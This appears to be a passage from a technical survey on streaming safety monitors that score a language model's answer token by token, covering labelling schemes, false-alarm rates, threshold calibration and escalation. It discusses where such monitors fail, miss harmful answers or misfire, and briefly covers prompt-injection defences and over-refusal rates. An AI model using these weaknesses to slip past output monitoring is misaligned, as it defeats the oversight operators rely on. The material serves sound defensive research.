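| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 98.2 | 87.8 | 2% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 92.8 | 78.6 | 7% | 37% |

Li and colleagues argue that such classifiers stop harmful answers late because they are more accurate with more text. In these results, though, the main problem is false alarms. The largest model caught more harmful answers from prefixes than from complete text (98% against 92%), but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. Some of these false alarms come from repeated checking, since a long answer gives the classifier hundreds of chances to make a mistake.

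A monitor that reads the primary model's activations can have the same problem. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one using only the score at the last token of each answer, which left the earlier scores unconstrained. On one dataset, its F1 was 0.84 when the last score decided the verdict and 0.51 when any token could trigger an alarm. The researchers then trained the scores of the first ten tokens of every answer towards "harmless" and those of the last ten towards the answer's true label, with penalties for scores that jumped around or fell. F1 with any token as a trigger rose to 0.83. On a second dataset, the monitor trained only on the last token had no such gap, so the size of the problem depends on the data.

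### Two answers with the same opening

One fix is to train the classifier on prefixes and give each prefix the label of the answer it came from, but the same prefix can then be labelled both safe and unsafe. For example, two answers to the question about the neighbour's dog might both begin, "Dogs that bark all night are often bored or anxious." The first then suggests that the neighbour walk the dog more, while the second explains how to hide a sedative in its food.

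The classifier then sees the same opening twice, once labelled safe and once labelled harmful. If it gives the opening a score of p, the standard training loss over the two examples is

−log(1 − p) − log(p)

This loss is lowest at p = 0.5, so training pushes the score of a harmless sentence about bored dogs towards 0.5, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. With more examples, the score moves towards the proportion of answers with that opening that turn out to be harmful. That proportion is usually far higher in training sets than in live traffic, so the score will be too high in deployment.

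Copying the label also mislabels a lot of text. In the dataset Li and colleagues built for their monitor, only 46% of the sentences in a typical set of harmful answers were themselves harmful. Even an answer's first word, such as "The", would count as harmful if the answer later became harmful.

A developer has to choose whether the classifier should detect if the text so far breaks the policy or estimate how likely the answer is to become harmful, because the two tasks call for different labels and different tests. For example, a score of 0.5 could be right as an estimate of future harm but would be wrong as a judgment of the text so far.

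### Labelling individual words

Li and colleagues labelled the harmful parts of each answer in their dataset, FineHarm, which contains about 29,000 requests with answers. A language model first labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers kept harmful answers only if they had at least one harmful sentence, and harmless answers only if they had none. Within harmful sentences, they then labelled content words, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful and function words, such as "of", as harmless.

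This rule is crude, and it marks "meat" as harmful in "hide the tablet in meat". The researchers also tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and comparing how likely each word was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. They judged both sets of labels worse than the rule's.

They used the dataset to train the Streaming Content Monitor, a Qwen2.5 model that scores each token as it arrives. During training, a second scorer reads the last token and judges the answer as a whole. An extra term in the loss links the two:

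L_logic = −log(1 − c_whole + c_whole × c_token)

Here c_whole is the score for the whole answer and c_token is the highest token score in it. If the whole answer scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The loss therefore trains the monitor to score at least one token as harmful in every harmful answer. The developers remove the whole-answer scorer before deployment because it can only score a finished answer.

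The 7-billion-parameter monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.5 on prefixes, compared with 78.6 for the same base model trained on complete answers, and flagged only 2% of harmless answers. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. The training and test answers came from the same dataset, so the monitor may do less well on other traffic.

Other developers label longer stretches of text, which are easier to judge than single words. *PGuard* divides each conversation into segments and trains the guard only at positions near the end of each segment. Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence classifier, with a label for each sentence.

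### Finding the token where harm begins

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe, using a small classification head on a Qwen3 model. A separate head scores the user's request.

To train it, the Qwen Team needed to know where each harmful answer first became harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method:

1. Take the answer up to a given token and have several language models write different continuations.
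2. Have the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard judge each completed answer. The prefix passes to the next step if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. Ask a much larger Qwen model whether the prefix is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
4. Find the first token at which both tests indicate harm. Label everything before it safe, and give that token and everything after it the label of the whole answer.

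The third step is needed because language models may continue a harmless opening with harmful text, especially after a harmful request. Without this step, the opening about bored dogs might be labelled unsafe because of what the other models wrote.

Judging partial text is somewhat less accurate than judging complete answers. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version has an average F1 of 81.1, against 83.9 for the version that reads complete answers. The streaming version is faster because it processes each token once, while the other has to reprocess the whole answer at every check.

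### A loss that leaves harmless openings alone

Cunningham and colleagues trained their streaming probe with one label for each whole exchange, without marking where harm begins. They changed the loss so that this label would have little effect on harmless openings.

The probe first produces a logit for each token, z_t, which is positive when the text looks harmful. Training averages the logits over the latest M tokens, with M = 16:

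z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

One odd token therefore can't produce a high score alone. The loss then compares each average with the label y, which is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one:

L = Σ w_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss used in the two-answer example, and σ again turns a logit into a score. The second sum runs over all scored positions s, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which was 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

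Suppose the first half of a harmful answer is a harmless opening with averaged logits of −4, and the second half has averaged logits of +3. If every position had equal weight, the loss would be about 2.03, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. With the new weights, the opening gets less than 0.1% of the total weight and the loss is 0.05, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss.

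The same weights penalize a false alarm heavily. For example, a harmless answer might have 100 scored positions, 99 of them at −4 and one at +3. Equal weights would give a loss of 0.05, because they average the one mistake with 99 correct scores. The new weights raise the loss to 2.80. The larger penalty suits a streaming monitor, where one high score can stop the whole answer.

Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging and weighting each reduced the number of harmful answers the probe missed, and that using both worked best. Their test can't show whether the probe flagged answers at the right moment, because they graded the harmfulness of each complete answer and counted a flag anywhere in it as a success, even if most of the harmful text had already appeared.

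### Forecasting the rest of the answer

StreamGuard, from Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tries to predict whether an answer will become harmful. For a request x and a prefix y up to token t, the training target is

v_t = (1/M) Σ O(x, y up to t, continuation m)

where M is the number of sampled continuations and O is a judge's harm score, from 0 to 1, for the completed answer. The main version used four continuations from each of four language models, so M was 16. If 12 of the 16 completed answers were fully harmful and the rest harmless, the target would be 0.75. The last token gets the actual label of the answer.

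In the dog example, both answers get the same target for their shared opening. If only one of the 16 continuations turns harmful, that target is about 0.06, even for the answer that later recommends a sedative. Copying final labels also produces a kind of forecast, but it depends on how many harmful answers happen to be in the dataset. With sampled continuations, the forecast depends instead on the choice of models that write them.

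StreamGuard's detection rate depends on which model writes the continuations. When only Llama 3 8B wrote them, StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence, compared with 85.9% when only Qwen2.5 7B did. An operator's primary model may continue the same opening differently from either.

The developers also tried different ways of combining the 16 scores, and the more sensitive methods flagged more harmful answers in time but raised more false alarms. Taking the highest score, so that a single harmful continuation was enough, flagged 95.1% of harmful answers in time and 6.8% of a set of safe answers that resemble harmful ones. Taking the average flagged 92.6% and 4.5%, and taking the lowest, which requires every continuation to be harmful, flagged 82.5% and 4.1%.

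A system can also use a forecast to check an alarm before stopping an answer. An answer about preventing overdoses, for instance, may contain an alarming phrase that the next sentence explains. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a small Qwen3Guard streaming model to raise the first alarm. A second model, built from the same one, then predicted how the answer would continue and reasoned about the whole. The system stopped the answer only if both models classified it as unsafe. On four collections of sensitive but harmless requests answered by GPT-4o, the average rate of unnecessary refusals was 7.2%, compared with 28.4% for the small streaming model alone. The primary model keeps writing while the second check runs, so correct alarms take effect later.

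### Early, late and premature

"Early" can mean that the monitor read only a small part of the answer, or that it raised the alarm soon after harm began. An alarm can be early in one sense but not the other. In the 600-token dog answer, the instructions for sedating the dog start at token 301 and their first sentence ends at token 320. An alarm at token 320 would come soon after harm began, but the monitor would have read more than half the answer.

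| First flag | Compared with the harmful text | Falls in the first harmful sentence | Flagged by the end of that sentence | Share of answer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 40 | Premature | No | Yes | 7% |
| Token 310 | Prompt | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Token 450 | Late | No | No | 75% |

Li and colleagues report speed as the share of the answer read before the flag, and by that measure the flag at token 40 looks best. Kavumba and colleagues would count it as on time because they accept any flag up to the end of the first harmful sentence. The Qwen Team uses a stricter measure, in which the first flag must fall inside that sentence.

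The Qwen Team tested the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The team had removed examples on which the annotators disagreed. By the team's measure, the classifier was right on about 86% of the answers. A harder test used 569 examples that included the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which is often long and disorganised. The classifier detected harm within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these.

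The 86% is less impressive than it seems, because a monitor that always raised an alarm at the first word would score 91%. Kavumba and colleagues found that in 91% of the 813 answers, the first harmful sentence is the first sentence of the answer. All 813 answers are harmful, so such a monitor would not be penalised for false alarms.

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, run in strict mode, on the same answers. StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard did better mainly because it caught more of the harmful answers. This test gives little evidence about whether it can wait through a long harmless opening before flagging an answer.

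In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors raise alarms too early. They chose 300 answers in which the harmful part was easy to locate, and people marked the first harmful token in each. Qwen3Guard's streaming version and the Streaming Content Monitor both tended to stop answers before that token. Fang and colleagues suggest that training on token labels taught these monitors to react to individual keywords.

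This is compatible with the 86%. If an answer's first sentence turns harmful at its fifteenth word and the classifier flags the third word, the flag is in the right sentence but still too early.

Whether an early alarm is a mistake depends on how else the answer might have ended. All the answers in this test appear to have contained harmful text, so an alarm before that text could have been a correct forecast or a lucky reaction to a keyword. To tell which, the test would also need safe answers with the same openings. Fang and colleagues compare where alarms fall across the whole set but do not report how many answers each monitor stopped too soon.

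Their own monitor, NExT-Guard, reuses a classifier trained on complete answers and needs no token labels. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, first converts the activations into features that may correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers then look for features that are more active in harmful examples than in safe ones:

s_j = (average in harmful examples − average in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

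They typically keep the 32 features with the highest s. A token's score is the sum of these features' activations, each multiplied by the feature's s. The monitor's alarms followed the distribution of the human marks much more closely than the alarms of the other two did.

NExT-Guard's accuracy is harder to judge. Its average F1 on answers is 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best other streaming monitor, but nearly all of that lead comes from one of three test sets. It is 3 points behind on one of the other two and level on the other.

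### Checking after a third of the answer

Even a classifier trained only on complete answers can extract a lot of information from a partial one. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues collected answers from seven open models to the same 6,000 requests. A language model labelled each answer by whether it complied with a malicious intent, and two people checked 1,050 of the labels.

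About half of the requests were labelled malicious, but at least 93% of the answers to them were safe. The request labels matched the answer labels only 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. Only 509 requests drew a harmful answer from any of the seven models, and 18 of those drew one from all seven. For example, when asked how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, one model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps.

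Blocking every request labelled malicious would therefore have prevented mostly safe answers. The gap is this large partly because, in two of the four sources, "malicious" meant that the request tried to override the model's instructions, not necessarily that it asked for anything harmful.

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on the first 10%, 20% and so on of each answer. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.04, because 3.6% of the test answers were harmful. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.05 from the request alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 after all of it. All five classifiers reached roughly 85% to 95% of their full-answer score after 30% of the answer.

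These results look much better than those of Li and colleagues for classifiers trained the same way, but the tests differ. Mishra and colleagues measured how well a classifier ranked answers at one fixed point. Li and colleagues set the threshold beforehand and let any of hundreds of prefixes trigger an alarm. A classifier can rank prefixes well and still flag too many harmless ones.

Refusals probably also made the task easier, since a few words such as "I can't help with that" are enough to judge the answer. The study doesn't report separate results for answers that begin harmlessly and become harmful later. The researchers didn't run a monitor that stopped answers, so they couldn't measure how many safe answers it would cut off. A live system would have to set its checkpoints by token count, because no one can tell that an answer is 30% complete until it is finished.

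### Comparing a partial answer with a finished one

An operator comparing a streaming classifier with the primary model can easily compare verdicts on different texts. The classifier may judge only the first 200 tokens of a 600-token answer, while the primary model rates the whole answer in a fresh conversation. If the classifier's label is "safe" and the primary model's is "unsafe", both can be right, because the harmful part may come after token 200. The labels can also be reversed when an answer quotes dangerous advice and then explains why nobody should follow it.

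Stopping the answer makes the problem worse because the ending is lost. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers would become harmful if they continued. The classifier flags 30 of them before any harmful text appears, along with 10 answers that would have remained harmless. For simplicity, assume that the primary model always correctly judges the text it is given.

| | All answers finish | Flagged answers stop |
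|---|---|---|
| Unsafe to both | 30 | 0 |
| Flagged by the classifier alone | 10 | 40 |
| Flagged by the primary model alone | 10 | 10 |
| Safe to both | 950 | 950 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | −0.02 |

If the answers are allowed to finish, the primary model confirms 30 of the classifier's 40 alarms. If each answer stops at the alarm, the primary model receives only 40 harmless openings and confirms none. Every alarm then looks false in the log, even though the classifier made the same decisions both times. Monitors that are better at stopping harm before it appears will therefore look worse in this comparison.

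Reviewers face the same difficulty. If they see only the opening about bored dogs, they can't tell whether the next sentence would have recommended exercise or a sedative. They can judge whether the text so far breaks the policy, but not whether a prediction about the rest of the answer is correct.

To make the verdicts comparable, the operator can give the primary model and the classifier the same prefix and ask both the same question. That question should be either whether the text so far breaks the policy or whether the finished answer is likely to. Comparing the verdicts still doesn't show which one was right about how the answer would end.

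To find out how an interrupted answer would have ended, the operator could stop showing it to the user but let the primary model finish it privately. This requires computing the rest of the answer and leaves the operator storing harmful text. If generation has already stopped, the primary model can generate several new endings from the saved opening. These would show how often that opening leads to harm, but not how the original answer would have ended.

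### Scoring without stopping

Silent scoring avoids the problem by recording the classifier's scores without acting on them. Every answer finishes as it would have without the classifier, so the operator can compare the complete text with the primary model's self-assessment and see when the first flag came. *PGuard* supports this by sending its scores alongside the generated tokens and leaving the application to report them or interrupt the answer. Cunningham and colleagues used silent scoring in a month-long shadow deployment.

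A classifier can require little computation when it reads the primary model's activations. *PGuard* added 0.8% to 2.3% to the total time on a 122-billion-parameter model. The developers can reduce the computation further by calculating a score only every few tokens, although versions that keep a memory of the answer still update that memory at every token.

The larger drawback is that users receive harmful answers that the classifier could have stopped. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the operator scores a random 1% without stopping any of them. About ten harmful answers from that sample would reach users in full each day, so collecting 100 to measure recall would take ten days. An operator might accept that for a policy about insults, but it would be much harder to justify for one about weapons.

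An older classifier can keep protecting users while a new one runs beside it without intervening. But the answers the older one stops will still be incomplete, so the operator should count them separately. Leaving them out would remove many of the clearest harmful cases and make the new classifier's recall look too low.

An operator can test the classifier on stored complete answers without exposing anyone to new harm. The operator feeds it each answer in the original chunks, records where it first flags the answer, and compares that point with where people say the harm begins. The stored set should include safe answers that open like the harmful ones, because the operator needs these to tell whether the classifier stops answers too soon. The set also needs new examples when the primary model changes, since the new version may begin its harmful answers differently.

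## Turning a running score into an alarm

A classifier that checks an answer 16 times has 16 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to interrupt a harmless answer. If each check has a false alarm rate of p and the n checks are independent, the share of harmless answers that set off at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless answers will trigger one within 16 checks. SentGuard's test answers averaged 16 chunks. For longer answers with 60 chunks, the share rises to 45%.

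### Correlated checks

Checks on the same answer are rarely independent, because each one usually rereads the text that the earlier ones read. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives limits that hold for any correlation between checks:

p ≤ share of harmless answers flagged ≤ min(1, np)

If each of 16 checks raises a false alarm on 1% of answers, the share of answers with at least one false alarm can range from 1%, when every check flags the same answers, to 16%, when no answer is flagged more than once. If the checks are independent, the share is about 15%, which is close to the worst case.

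Medical researchers have the same problem when they repeatedly test a trial's results as patients join. Each test includes all the earlier patients, much as each check of a growing answer includes all the earlier text. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often such tests would find a difference between two equally good treatments. The table uses a false alarm rate of 5% per check.

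| Number of checks | Independent checks | Accumulating data | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 50% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 100% |

The trial figures are only a rough guide to classifiers, because one new sentence can change a classifier's score far more than one new patient changes an average.

An operator can compensate by making each check stricter. The Šidák correction, which *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) applies to repeated checks of a model's written reasoning, sets the rate per check at

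p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)

where α is the target for the whole text. For a 5% target over ten checks, this gives 0.51% per check. Pocock's figure for accumulating data is 1.06%, about twice as lenient. An operator who ignored the correlation would therefore set the threshold stricter than necessary and miss more harm. But operators don't know the correlation in advance, and answers vary in length. It is simpler to count false alarms per whole answer and choose the threshold from that count.

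### One threshold for the whole conversation

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied about the simplest rule of this kind. At each step t, which can be a token, a sentence or a turn, the classifier gives a safety score s_t. This score is high when the text looks safe, the reverse of the scores in earlier sections. The monitor raises an alarm the first time that

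s_t < λ

The threshold λ is the same at every step, and a later high score doesn't cancel the alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues judge such a monitor by three measures. The false alarm risk is the probability that a safe answer or conversation sets off an alarm at any step. Power, or recall, is the share of unsafe answers or conversations that set off an alarm at any step. Detection delay is the share of steps that have passed when the alarm comes, averaged over the unsafe cases the monitor catches.

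Setting λ equal to the acceptable false alarm risk can cause far more false alarms than intended, even if the scores are accurate probabilities. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an invented example. Suppose 99% of attempts at a task have a 0.5% chance of success, the other 1% have a 50% chance, and the scores equal these chances exactly. Stopping every attempt that scores below 1% stops about half of those that would have succeeded, because the larger group produces about half of all successes.

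The operator instead needs a calibration set of labelled answers. For each safe answer in the set, the operator records the lowest safety score it reaches, because any threshold λ above that score would raise a false alarm. Suppose the set has 100 safe answers, the five lowest recorded scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.40, and the operator will accept a false alarm risk of ε = 5%.

Conformal risk control chooses the highest λ for which

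(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of false alarms among the n safe answers. Four false alarms give 5/101, or 4.95%, and five give 5.94%. The threshold is therefore 0.40, which flags the four answers below it. This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The particular set in hand may still produce a threshold with a risk above 5%.

The stricter method uses an upper confidence bound and chooses the highest λ for which

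U(k, n) ≤ ε

Here U is the highest false alarm rate that is still plausible after k false alarms in n answers. At 95% confidence, by Gao's figures, four false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to 8.92%, and one in 100 with up to 4.66%. The operator can therefore allow only one, and the threshold falls to 0.15. A harmful answer whose score bottoms out at 0.25 would set off an alarm at the first threshold but not at the second. (Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly different bound, with the same logic.)

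This method also needs more data. To support a 5% target with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 59 safe answers in the calibration set, even if none of them triggers an alarm, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Similarly, a 1% target needs 299 safe answers and a 0.1% target needs 2,995. The answers must be independent, so ten answers from one conversation can't be counted as ten.

An operator who worries more about missed harm than false alarms can instead calibrate on unsafe examples, picking the lowest λ that keeps the share of missed ones under a target. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on maths solutions, where it worked as intended but produced many false alarms when the target was low. A single threshold can't guarantee that both error rates stay under their targets unless the scores separate safe from unsafe answers well enough.

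### When live answers differ from the calibration set

Both guarantees assume that the calibration examples resemble the traffic the monitor will see. A change in the share of unsafe answers alone doesn't break the limit on false alarms, because that limit applies only to safe answers. Other changes can break it, such as a new mix of harmless requests or longer answers from the primary model, which the monitor checks more times.

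*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied monitors that compare the text of AI agents' replies. Its calibrated thresholds raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, they flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced the number of real cases caught from 11 of 19 to 1. Templates and formats changed together, so the study can't show which caused the failure.

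### Using the history of scores

A single threshold takes no account of how a score got where it is. A score that has slid from 0.9 to 0.5 over six turns counts the same as one that has stayed at 0.5 throughout. The e-valuator, the method that Sadhuka and colleagues introduce, uses the whole sequence. It compares how likely the scores so far would be in an unsafe conversation and in a safe one:

M_t = p_unsafe(s_1, …, s_t) / p_safe(s_1, …, s_t)

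If the conversation is safe, M_t behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and plays a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that M_t ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the conversation runs. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M_t reaches 20. Suppose a low score is three times as likely in an unsafe conversation as in a safe one, regardless of the scores before it. If the first three scores are low, M_t rises to 3, then 9, then 27, which sets off the alarm.

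The guarantee is exact only if the two probabilities are exact. In practice, the e-valuator estimates their ratio from labelled examples, using a small classifier for each step. Errors in these estimates can raise the false alarm rate above the target, so a second version sets its threshold from the highest M_t that each safe calibration example reaches, much as λ is calibrated.

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with the single threshold on two collections of harmful text. The first contains conversations in which people tried over several turns to get harmful answers from a model, with ratings of whether they succeeded. The score at each turn was the probability of "safe" that Llama Guard assigned to the conversation so far. The second collection, FineHarm, contains single answers, which the Streaming Content Monitor scored token by token.

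All the monitors kept false alarms within the target. On FineHarm, recall was close to 100%, but that monitor had been trained on the same dataset. On the conversations, recall stayed below 80%. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest recall on them, but the single threshold raised alarms earlier.

The paper plots these results as curves without printing the values. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the single threshold caught 32% of harmful conversations, with alarms after about 26% of the conversation on average, while the e-valuator caught 54%, with alarms after about 55%. The paper's text supports the direction of both differences but not the exact numbers, and the summary wrongly describes FineHarm as multi-turn, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

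### Why the earlier alarm may not be faster

The average delay covers only the conversations that a monitor catches. A monitor that catches only blatant cases, which look bad from the second turn, will have a short average delay. If it also began to catch harm that builds up slowly, its average delay would get longer even though it had improved.

Based on a rough check of the summary's figures, the e-valuator was probably slower than the single threshold on some of the conversations that both caught. If it had caught the same 32% of conversations just as early, the additional 22% would have had to set off alarms after 97% of the conversation on average to bring its overall average up to 55%, which is possible but extreme.

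A fairer comparison counts each missed conversation as running to the end. The share of a harmful conversation that passes before an alarm is then

0.32 × 26% + 0.68 × 100% ≈ 76%

for the single threshold, and

0.54 × 55% + 0.46 × 100% ≈ 76%

for the e-valuator. On this measure, the two are tied. The single threshold's earlier alarms almost exactly make up for its lower recall, and a user would go through about three-quarters of a harmful conversation with either monitor.

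The single threshold's speed advantage looks more real on maths solutions. According to the summary, both methods caught about 80% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions at a 20% false alarm target. The single threshold did so after about 35% of the solution, and the e-valuator after about 40%.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite in their own tests. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with a false alarm target of 40%, the e-valuator caught 78% of failed attempts and a calibrated single threshold caught 36%. The e-valuator also needed fewer steps on average, 3.2 against 4.3. But the single threshold raised false alarms on only 12% of successful attempts, far below the target, and could have caught more failures at a rate closer to 40%. There may have been no threshold closer to the target, because the scores came from a model that wrote its estimates as text,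 and such estimates tend to repeat a few round numbers.

### The primary model's own token probabilities

An external classifier adds computation at every step, whereas the primary model already computes a probability for each token it writes. Schirmer and colleagues tested whether those probabilities could replace the external score. For each step of a maths solution by Mistral 7B, they took the probability of the least likely token:

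s_k = min over tokens j in step k of log p(token j | everything before it)

A low value means the model was unusually unsure at some point in the step. With a false alarm target of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong solutions. Random alarms on 30% of solutions would catch 30% of the wrong ones, so the token probabilities carried only a little information. A separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge mathematical steps caught more than 90%of the wrong solutions.

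The test concerned mathematical correctness, and the result could be worse for detecting harm. A model may generate an algebra mistake with less confidence, but it can generate a harmful answer as confidently as a harmless one. The primary model could give the dose of a sedative for the neighbour's dog with high confidence in every token.

### Good ranking without usable alarms

No calibration method helps much if safe and harmful cases overlap among the most suspicious scores. AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, while an alarm uses only one. Suppose 8% of safe answers look more suspicious than every harmful answer, and the other 92% look less suspicious than every harmful answer. AUROC is then 0.92, which sounds good, but any threshold with a false alarm rate below 8% catches no harmful answers.

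Gao found almost this pattern. The study tested activation-reading monitors on four prediction tasks, with thresholds fixed in advance at 95% confidence. In one task, the monitor had to predict whether an AI agent would follow an instruction planted in a document the agent had just read. The first two rows of the table are for monitors that also used features of the text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at 5% target (actual false alarm rate) | Recall at 10% target (actual false alarm rate) |
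|---|---|---|---|
| The request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| The model will refuse | 0.93 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| The agent will follow a planted instruction (last token) | 0.80 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| The same, from averaged activations | 0.92 | 0% (0%) | 11% (0%) |
| The agent will fail a web task | 0.87 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitor that averaged activations caught none of 38 cases at the 5% target, despite its AUROC of 0.92. This is partly because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while the alarms were for cases of up to ten attempts. Any safe attempt in a case could raise a false alarm, so the threshold had to be much stricter. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore labels this test as having too little data.

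The last-token monitor failed differently. Its threshold should have kept false alarms under 10%, but it raised them on 14 of 75 cases. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the two sets almost certainly differed. The web task had only 23 independent safe examples for calibration, too few for even a 10% target at this level of confidence. Its monitors raised no alarms at all, so reporting a false alarm rate of zero would have been misleading.

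AUROC can fall while the alarms improve. When Gao trained a refusal monitor for low false alarm rates, AUROC dropped from 0.93 to 0.92, but recall at the 10% target rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a version aimed at the 5% target lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

Scores that take only a few values are also hard to tune to a strict false alarm rate. *PrefixGuard* (2026) introduces monitors that warn when an AI agent's task is about to fail. At a 10% false alarm target, 25 of 48 test runs produced no alarms. Successful tasks had often reached the highest risk level during calibration, so any threshold that met the target had to be higher than any score could reach. In its best case, the same method caught 84% of failures and raised false alarms on 8.8% of successful tasks. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a classifier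 for text and images whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so it can't be tuned for a strict false alarm rate. With a looser threshold chosen for early detection, it interrupted 95% of harmful answers when it checked them sentence by sentence.

### What happens after an alarm

The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on what each alarm triggers. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the monitor flags 80% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day, the monitor raises 800 correct alarms and about 9,990 false ones.

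If every alarm stops the answer, nearly 10,000 people a day lose a harmless answer. But stopping is the fastest response and limits exposure to harmful content the most, so it makes sense when the policy covers severe harm or the score leaves little doubt that the answer violates it.

If people review every alarm instead, at two minutes each, the work takes about 360 hours a day, or 45 full-time reviewers. Human review is also too slow to protect the user while the answer is streaming, unless the software holds it back.

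A second, stronger automatic check can reduce both problems. If it clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the correct ones, about 500 false alarms and 720 correct ones remain, and five reviewers can read them all. Overall recall falls from 80% to 72% because the second check wrongly clears some harmful answers.

The software can also hand the conversation to another model, perhaps a more cautious one. A user with a harmless question still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm than if the software had simply stopped. But the user has to wait for the new answer, the application has to remove the old one, and the second model's answer needs checking too. None of the studies in this section tests this kind of handoff.

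When an alarm only triggers another check, the operator can set the first threshold to limit missed harm and the second to limit unnecessary refusals. In an earlier version of their two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples from internal tests. They set the second so that the stronger classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat.

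A monitor can also escalate cases when its classifier is uncertain. When the image-and-text classifier referred the half of cases it was least sure about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The error rate on the referred half was therefore about 29%, so the cases with low confidence were in fact harder. Referring half of all traffic would be too expensive for most services, but Kramár and colleagues needed to refer only about 8%.

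A second check can reduce the work of human reviewers by refusing more inputs automatically. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested this in a defence for AI systems that use outside tools. Adding a model as a reviewer cut the share of test traffic sent to human reviewers from 68.5% to 38.6%, but it raised the share of harmless traffic refused without human review from 1.5% to 4.7%. The model suggested letting 93 inputs through, but the system's rules allowed it only to make outcomes stricter. About 70% of the test inputs were malicious. Ordinary traffic contains a much smaller share of attacks, so far more of the automatic refusals would be mistakes.

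The reviewing model took about 2.5 seconds per input, long enough for a chat at 60 tokens a second to stream another 150 tokens.

### Disagreement as a reason to escalate

When the classifier flags an answer that the primary model rates as safe, a stronger check works well because the operator doesn't have to decide in advance which of the two to trust. The operator would have to make that choice if the only options were to stop the answer or ignore the alarm.

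Disagreement between two models helps most when the primary model's own uncertainty doesn't already reveal its mistakes. *RetinaGuard* (2026) describes a system that screens eye images and uses a second model to help decide which cases to refer. With a weaker primary model, disagreement raised the AUROC for identifying errors by 0.058 over the primary model's uncertainty alone. With a stronger one, it added only 0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.033. The system adjusted by consulting the second model less often with the stronger primary model (7.7% of cases) than with the weaker one (24.8%).

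Results on eye disease may not carry over to chat safety, so an operator would have to measure the benefit on their own pair of models. They have some reason to expect one, because a primary model tends to rate its own text leniently in the conversation where it wrote it, so its own signals may miss harm that a separate classifier detects.

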